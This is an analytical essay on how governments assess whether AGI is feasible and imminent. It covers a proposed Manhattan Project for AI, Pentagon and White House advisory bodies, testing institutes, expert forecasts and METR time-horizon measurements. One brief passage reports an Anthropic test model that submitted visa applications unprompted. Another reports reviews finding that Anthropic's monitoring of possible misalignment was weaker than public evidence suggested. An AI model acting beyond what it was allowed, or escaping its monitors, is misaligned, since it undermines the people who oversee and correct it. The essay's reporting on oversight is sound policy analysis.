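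Bad advice about AGI also does a different kind of harm from bad advice about a megaproject. If Kennedy's advisers had wrongly told him that nobody could land on the Moon, Apollo would probably not have happened. If advisers wrongly tell a government that AGI is impossible, a company may build it anyway and the government will be unprepared. If they wrongly say it is imminent, the government may spend heavily or write rules for machines that never get built. Preparing for AGI usually costs much less than building it, so a government can have good reason to prepare even when AGI seems too unlikely to justify funding it.

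AI companies hold the best evidence about whether AGI is feasible. They know how their unreleased models perform, what each improvement cost and which experiments failed, and they largely choose how much of this officials see. In 1942, by contrast, the US government was paying for most of the American work on the atomic bomb and could demand the results.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for a government AGI programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade and other economic relations with China affect American security. All twelve members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon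 would give the industry its highest priority for supplies.

The Commission's 2024 definition of AGI set two different targets. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched a competent person in every field would meet the first target but fall well short of the second, and reaching the second might take years and many billions of dollars more. The Commission still had not settled on one target when *Two Loops* (2026), its working paper, referred readers back to the 2024 definition.

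The recommendation appears in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which compares the two countries' chips, computing power, cloud services, models and data, and puts the United States ahead in most of them. The comparison is useful evidence about who would win a race, but it does not show that anyone can build a machine that outthinks the best human minds at everything. The recommendation gives no date, cost or odds of success, whereas Roosevelt had rough estimates of all three before he approved the factories for the bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained the same day, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

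The Commission had heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings that year, but only one hearing was about emerging technologies. Congress had not asked it whether AGI was possible. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also advising the head of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. One member's interests cannot explain a unanimous vote, but they are a reason to want a technical review from outside the Commission.

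Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that he did so because AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them.

American planners reasoned similarly about Germany in 1942. The argument is a sensible one for continuing research and spending more on finding out what China is doing. It is a weaker argument for a crash programme, because no evidence could count against it. If intelligence officers reported that China was far behind, someone who took Kuiken's advice would discount the report. The fact that everyone is pursuing a technology also does not show that they will succeed, as Japan's rivals learned when they hurried to match its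 Fifth Generation computers.

### Manhattan, Apollo or neither

Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, think the Commission should have taken the Apollo programme as its model instead of the Manhattan Project (*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). They estimate that each project took about 0.4% of American output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion now. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses.

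They expect AGI to be useful in so many fields that the country that applies it most widely will gain more than the country that invents it, and they think a secret military programme would be bad at spreading it. They also think secrecy would frighten the public, as nuclear power's association with bombs did, and would provoke China into a race to build data centres and power stations, which China might win. Their programme would pay for education, energy, safety research and help for small businesses. It would also fund approaches to AGI that companies neglect, in case the current one fails. This resembles the decision in 1942 to pursue several ways of making bomb material, and is probably the proposal's strongest response to technical uncertainty.

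Apollo is an odd example of how to avoid a race, though, because Kennedy chose the Moon as a contest his advisers told him the United States could win. Chessen and Martell write mostly about how to organise a programme and its purpose. They don't define AGI or estimate when anyone could build it, so a government that preferred their model would still need a feasibility assessment.

A more basic objection applies to both models. Anyone could recognise when each project had succeeded, because one had to produce a nuclear explosion and the other had to put a man on the Moon. The leaders of an AGI programme that used the Commission's definition could announce success early by meeting the easier half of it, or spend decades pursuing the harder half.

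The advisers on both projects could also estimate what was missing, in kilograms of uranium or tonnes to lift into orbit. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for AGI, and experts disagree about whether AGI needs a new invention.

Private companies would not have built an atomic bomb or flown to the Moon with their own money at the time. AI companies are already spending heavily, so a government programme might mostly pay for work that would happen anyway. Its supporters can reply that companies underinvest in some things the country needs, such as protecting their models from theft. That is a good reason to fund those things, but the government could do so without a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

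Both sides also deliberately chose successful projects as comparisons. The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Fifth Generation were large national programmes to build something that did not exist, but nobody campaigns for AGI by comparing it to either. The hydrogen bomb may be a closer parallel than any of these, because Truman committed the country before anyone had a design that worked. The hydrogen bomb comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, since AI models improve from year to year and anyone can test the released ones, while Truman's advisers had only calculations.

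In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an AI programme that the American government likened to the Manhattan Project. According to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and the national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. Its success therefore depends much more on how well scientists can use AI than on whether anyone builds AGI.

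### The Pentagon's steering committee

In December 2025 Congress ordered a study of AGI in section 1535 of its annual defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025), which reproduces the text, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, intelligence, purchasing and finance.

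Of the American bodies now advising on AI, this committee has the instructions closest to a feasibility question. It must analyse where existing and new technologies are heading "across multiple time horizons" and which of them could lead to AGI. Congress listed some to consider, including today's most advanced models, software agents, chips modelled on the brain and ideas from cognitive science. This range is much broader than the one JASON used to judge AGI in 2017. The committee must also assess whether rival countries are pursuing AGI, and write policies for adopting and controlling very advanced systems.

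Congress did not define AGI, so the committee will have to choose a definition before it can say anything useful about when AGI might arrive. It also did not ask the committee for probabilities, or for the results that would show a forecast to be wrong.

The members are very senior, which should help them get the Pentagon to act on their findings. But they are not independent, since they run the organisations that would buy and use the technology. Few of them could judge a technical forecast themselves, so they will have to rely on staff or outside experts. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and that busy members may hand the work to subordinates who will write whatever satisfies the law.

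The committee must meet at least every three months and send Congress its report by 31 January 2027. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary in March asking for a briefing on the plans. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the committee may have been meeting without public notice. If it had not started by then, a quarterly schedule would allow only two or three meetings before the deadline.

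The Pentagon's leaders had also publicly decided to move quickly. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The committee could still change how the Pentagon carries out that strategy.

Congress learned something from earlier disputes, such as the one over Richard Garwin's secret review of the supersonic airliner. The law now requires the Pentagon to publish an unclassified report, with any classified material in a separate annex. The committee also continues until the end of 2027, so it has eleven months to correct its forecasts if the technology develops differently than it expected.

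### The Super Intelligence Force and PCAST

In early October 2026 President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. His administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Researchers generally use that term for a machine far more capable than any human, so the new usage makes official statements harder to interpret. The government says on its website that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. It then talks about building the largest "ecosystem", which could mean selling the most chips and software, something a country could do without building AGI.

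Four officials lead the Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. None of them has worked as a scientist. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no legal authority. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due.

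At that first meeting the Force agreed to commission a report from PCAST, the president's science council. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and other dangers from technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". All three concern risk, and the Force did not ask PCAST whether or when anyone could build AGI. It also did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting such incidents. PCAST does not appear to have published anything on the three subjects by early December.

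The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's job as advising the president and recommending how to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. Because the second task takes leadership as the goal, advisers may be reluctant to recommend slowing down or stopping. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Trump's first thirteen members, named in March. Twelve were technology executives or investors, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which builds its own models.

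There is a reasonable case for including members from AI companies, just as a review of rockets in 1961 would have needed people from NASA. Company members know what computing power costs, how long a data centre takes to build and how quickly their own models are improving, and no university professor can see all of that. They have also risked large sums on their judgement.

But executives have a stake in nearly every answer. A chip-maker gains if the president believes that AGI is close and needs more chips. The head of an AI company may want investors to think its models are extremely capable, but regulators to think they are safe. These interests partly conflict, so their effect on a joint report is hard to predict, and a reader cannot simply correct for optimism. PCAST's third subject is the most awkward, because company heads are advising on how accountable companies should be for their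 own models.

Executives may not be the best source of the private evidence. Officials who read Edward Teller's letters about the X-ray laser would have learned more from the manager who ran the programme. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a company's models are progressing should hear from the people who run its experiments as well as from the chief executive. PCAST could also use panels of outside scientists, as Eisenhower's council did. PCAST's own membership would then matter less than who sat on the panels and whether PCAST published the panels' findings unchanged.

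### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in late 2023 to examine the most advanced models. The British one, part of the science ministry, is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, in the Commerce Department, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

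Unlike every other body here, they have staff who test models themselves. CyberScoop reports that the American centre has worked informally with OpenAI and Anthropic to test how well their models can hack computers or help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. In principle this is the same kind of check that Basil Rose made on Britain's ZETA fusion machine, a measurement by someone other than the people announcing the result. But the arrangement mostly depends on the companies' goodwill, and the testers might not see a model until it is nearly ready for release.

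The testers can also examine some competitors' models. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites the centre's published evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation covers only what DeepSeek chose to release, but it is still much better evidence than the assumption that China might surprise everyone.

The institutes test a particular model's current abilities, especially those that could cause harm. They do not assess whether AGI is feasible. Repeating the same tests on each new model can show how fast abilities are growing, but concluding from that trend that AGI is feasible requires a further argument.

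In June, officials told the American centre to stop publishing reports on its reviews while they put a new executive order into effect, according to an account by unnamed sources repeated in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre's director left after three months in the job. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

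Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed report on how a model helps with hacking could teach people to do it, and companies may show more to testers who keep what they learn confidential. Reporting to the White House also has advantages. Eisenhower's science committee was useful largely because it advised the president directly. But if testers both answer to political staff and publish nothing, Congress and the public cannot tell whether anyone has softened a finding. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because nobody has written down who may change a report.

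Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for establishing the centre in law. It describes the jostling among officials when Anthropic's model Mythos first alarmed the White House. Seven officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries, joined the early discussions, and the centre's head held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. A law could guarantee the centre's testers a place in such discussions and a right to publish. It would not guarantee the centre's survival, since the Office of Technology Assessment was also established by law and Congress still defunded it in 1995.

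### International panels and the academies

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts write, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations. It comes closer to a forecast than the other international efforts. The second edition, published in February 2026, says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its existing pace or speed up dramatically. This range accurately reflects a divided field, but without probabilities it gives little help to a minister who has to choose one plan.

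The United Nations General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with forty members serving in a personal capacity. The United States voted against their appointment the following February. The panel must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year, and it published its first findings in July 2026. It can draw on experts from many countries that have no AI company to protect, but it cannot require companies to disclose anything. Its remit also excludes the military uses that worry the American commissioners most.

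A panel of forty AI experts will inevitably include people whose salaries or research grants come from the industry, from governments or from charities with strong views about AI. Members have to declare conflicts of interest, which helps readers judge their opinions but does not remove the conflicts. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who understand the newest models.

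The US National Academies have also studied AI. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes their work on AI's use in research, its effects on jobs, its benefits and dangers in biotechnology, and its consequences for computer security. None of the studies it lists is about whether AGI is feasible.

### Feasibility and risk

| Body | Who answers | The question | Does it cover feasibility? |
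|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission | Twelve commissioners | How economic ties with China affect US security | No, although it recommended building AGI |
| Pentagon steering committee | Senior officers and officials | Which technologies could lead to AGI, what rivals are doing and how to prepare | Partly, but with no definition or required odds |
| PCAST, for the Super Intelligence Force | Mostly technology executives and investors | Three kinds of risk | No |
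| US and British testing institutes | Government technical staff | What particular models can do, especially harmful things | No, though their results are evidence |
| International AI Safety Report | Over a hundred experts | Abilities, risks and safeguards | A range of possible progress, without odds |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts | Opportunities, risks and effects | Not directly |

The emphasis on risk is partly sensible. A model that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it AGI, and officials can measure that ability without defining AGI. Advisers who spent a year arguing about whether AGI is possible might neglect systems already in use.

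But advice about risk contains a forecast even if nobody asks for one. Suppose PCAST recommends that a human approve every important action an AI system takes. That might work for a system that takes ten such actions a day, but fail for one that takes ten thousand, many of which its supervisor cannot understand. To recommend anything that will last five years, the council has to assume something about how capable the models will be by then. If it doesn't state that assumption, the president will be acting on a feasibility assessment that nobody has checked.

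## What evidence could test a claim about AGI

Nobody can check a forecast about AGI until the forecaster specifies what events would make it true. Governments, companies and researchers use the term for machines of very different ability, and the choice of definition can change the forecast date by decades.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who had published work on AI. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports both figures and explains that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. That can hardly account for all 69 years, since machines that were better than people at every task would also be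 better at running businesses and installing machines. Some of the gap probably comes from how people respond to questions. The review notes that different wordings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

RAND's review mostly uses a definition that is easier to meet, a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people across many fields. A machine could meet it and still fail at many tasks, so neither survey date applies directly to this definition.

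A testable claim would specify the tasks, how often the machine must succeed, how much help it may have, a deadline, and the probability of meeting it. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will complete, without help, at least 80% of a set of month-long projects that ten software companies gave their engineers in 2027. We would know by early 2029 whether this had happened, though it doesn't define AGI and may turn out to be the wrong thing to measure. JASON's 2017 advice on AGI didn't include a date or a test.

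### Asking the experts

A survey shows what a field believes, and those beliefs can change quickly. In a similar survey a year before Grace's, the median dates were 2060 for machines better at every task and 2164 for full automation. Grace's medians were 13 and 48 years earlier. Language models had improved a great deal in between, so it was reasonable to expect both events sooner, but estimates that moved so far in a year cannot have been very firm. Researchers who build AI systems know a lot about why a method works, but their job gives them little practice at predicting dates.

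Forecasting panels try to correct this by questioning the same people repeatedly and including "superforecasters", who predicted events unusually well in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute polled such a panel in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

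The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years. No forecast of when AGI will arrive has been resolved yet, so nobody can tell whether their skill carries over to that question. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. This agreement probably strengthens the case for an earlier date, but by less than it seems, because the people behind these methods read one another's work and look at many of the same charts. Similarly, the atomic energy commissioners of 1949 had all read the same report.

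### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which a model gets a score. The answers may leak into a model's training data, and companies may also train their models for the test. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models come close to the maximum score. A score also has no natural unit, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model is 60% of the way to AGI.

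The subject of the test matters too. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models in those fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work whose answers are harder to check.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person. It collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and times skilled people doing them or estimates how long they would take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 27-hour horizon means that the model completes, about half the time, tasks that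 would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish one in an hour.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a much shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

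The measurements are less exact than the chart suggests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had guessed some of the human completion times. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so it is hard to say whether that forecast was right.

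Better measurements will take a lot of labor. If METR timed two people on each of fifty month-long tasks, it would need 16,700 hours of skilled work, or more than eight years for one person working full time.

METR's tasks also differ from ordinary jobs. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that all the tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. The November update added tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results may soon be out of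 date.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Naam uses models' benchmark scores to estimate the horizon METR would find at 80% success. The estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in about a year and a half. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, although four months of data from one company is little evidence.

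### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so a 27-hour horizon would have to double about 2.6 times to reach it. That would take about 9 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 18 months if it doubles every seven.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month, 167 hours | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
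| A working year, 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The horizon keeps growing at one of these two rates. It could slow down if companies run short of computing power, or speed up if AI does more of the research.
- The starting figure is right. If the true horizon is 12 hours, a working month is 3.8 doublings away, which takes almost 14 months at the faster rate.
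- A month-long task is like a day-long one, only longer. In practice people spend much of a month-long project finding out what the client wants and revising the plan.
- Succeeding half the time is good enough. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth as long, reaching a month at that standard takes another 2.3 doublings, or 8 to 16 months more.
- Public models are the best ones. A company may already have something better that it has not released.

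Even if every assumption held, the result would be the date when a model could complete half of a set of tidy, month-long software tasks. That is not a date for AGI, which means being able to do most intellectual work.

No one knows what time horizon AGI would need, either. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's chart to predict when AI would replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had assumed a three-year horizon at 80% success. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been a good judgement, but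 METR had not measured the horizon required. At the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier.

The extrapolation is still useful because it can be shown to be wrong. By September 2027, the horizon would be about 167 hours on the faster trend and about 69 hours on the slower one. If METR can still measure horizons that long, it will be able to tell which was closer.

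### Companies' records of AI doing research

Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help more, progress will be faster than the past trend. Only AI companies can observe this directly.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is striking even if the exact figures are wrong. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the percentage may not reflect how important the work Claude led was.

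Code is easier to count, but it is a poor measure of progress. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer from Anthropic's code output how much AI speeds up its researchers, and notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers spend half their time on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding would only double their pace. When code takes little effort to write, programmers may also try many ideas they would previously have dismissed, most of which lead nowhere.

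Staff surveys have similar problems. Anthropic used one in February 2026 to help argue that a catastrophe caused by its models automating research was very unlikely. In a review that May, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An official who read only the survey would have reached the same conclusion on poor evidence, and might trust the next survey too.

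### What access adds

In October, three METR researchers published a review of another part of Anthropic's argument, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's internal risk report. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

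After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had only the public version could not have corrected for the omissions, because they did not know what was missing. The review concerned safety, but a company's claim that AGI is near could look just as different to someone who had seen the failed experiments.

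METR had much more access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the central estimate as 1.9. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

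In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier October review, but METR had seen much less evidence for that one. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, which is a valuable safeguard. A veto is worse than redaction because readers never learn about a review that a company blocks. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but did not.

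### 2027 or 2050?

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had chosen dates around 2050 only six months earlier.

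The definitions do not explain the gap. The panel's AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, which should be easier than beating the top experts. But it has to do so in every non-physical occupation, so one difficult occupation could delay the milestone, though probably not by twenty years.

Newer evidence explains some of the disagreement. The panel answered before METR published its two November reports, which might have changed some minds. But Kokotajlo already expected AI to replace programmers by mid-2028 when the panel was answering, so the camps disagreed well before METR published anything about Anthropic.

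They seem to differ mainly over what happens after AI becomes good at AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies how fast AI might take off, writes that METR's findings strongly persuaded him that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and even a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it. Davidson thinks the recent doubling of speed rules out the strongest form of this objection, but that computing shortages could still arise later.

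A further step is turning better AI research into better AI for law, management or teaching, where answers are hard to check and feedback may take years. The panel's date implies that at least one of these steps will take a long time, while the AI Futures Project's forecast requires all of them to go quickly.

The group's record gives some reason to doubt its dates, but little reason to doubt the direction it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. They deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to grade.

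Their new forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model implied less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues look for faults in their model that would explain the surprise. But METR's estimate may also be too high. If the true figure is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, then AI has sped up progress by only about a quarter.

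The AI Futures Project and the panel make different predictions about the next year. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI should soon be designing evaluations that METR's staff find useful and choosing research projects that experienced scientists would have chosen. If models pass month-long coding tests in 2027 but still fail at these tasks, the panel's dates will seem much more plausible.

### Proposals for assessing claims

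Governments can prepare before deciding which camp is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials agree in advance on observations that would make them reconsider their plans, and suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

One objection to triggers is that AI may advance too quickly for governments to respond. Going from 27 hours to 80 hours, the length of a two-week project, takes 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at the faster rate. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in about the same time. A committee that starts planning when one trigger is met may not have agreed on its terms of reference before the next is met. The best solution is to write the response along with the trigger, so that officials only have to confirm the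 measurement and start work. RAND's reviewers also want monitoring far more often than once a year. Somebody outside the companies would have to judge what "substantially automating" means, because otherwise the companies would decide when the trigger had been met.

RAND's reviewers also want independent specialists to look for faults in the most influential forecasting models, as other scientists do with climate models. The specialists would change the assumptions to see how far the predicted date moved, and compare past predictions with what happened. Secrecy limits such checks. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, for example, rests on an estimate that Anthropic's rivals, critics and customers cannot reconstruct. Governments could give the specialists confidential access on the terms METR had, with the right to disclose what a company withheld and whether it mattered. Readers would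 still have to trust the specialists, but two teams working separately from the same data would deserve more trust than one, as the British and American committees together did in 1941.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes a stronger proposal for a government-run AGI programme, which would give experts power as well as access. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, each time they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a set list. The project could pass certain checkpoints only after showing that it was safe to continue.

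The people qualified to sit on such a board have often worked for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to work for them later. Industry influence would do more damage on a board with binding powers than on an advisory committee, whose advice a president can ignore. Hastings-Woodhouse partly addresses this problem by separating the people who measure risks from those who manage them, and by giving staff a protected way to dissent. Congress could add limits on shareholdings and future jobs. A binding board would also decide whether AGI is worth the danger, which is a political question. It might be enough to let the board demand tests and publish its findings, and to require the president to explain any decision to overrule it.

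Governments could also test companies' claims about AGI in stages, as DARPA does with claims about quantum computers. Outsiders might first repeat a company's own tests. They could then set month-long tasks that the company had never seen, and finally compare its models with people in a real office over several months. The obstacle is that there is no agreed target for AGI.

Officials can avoid that problem by choosing a separate target for each decision. An energy ministry considering new power stations needs to know how much paid work AI will do in ten years. A defence ministry may care more about whether AI can plan a cyberattack without help. The Pentagon's steering committee, which has to pick a definition, could pick several.

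Getting the companies to take part would be harder, since most of them do not need the money. But they do want things from governments, including contracts, land, electricity and permission to export. If a company says AGI is two years away and asks for public help on that basis, the government could reasonably require it to pass the first stage before giving it any.
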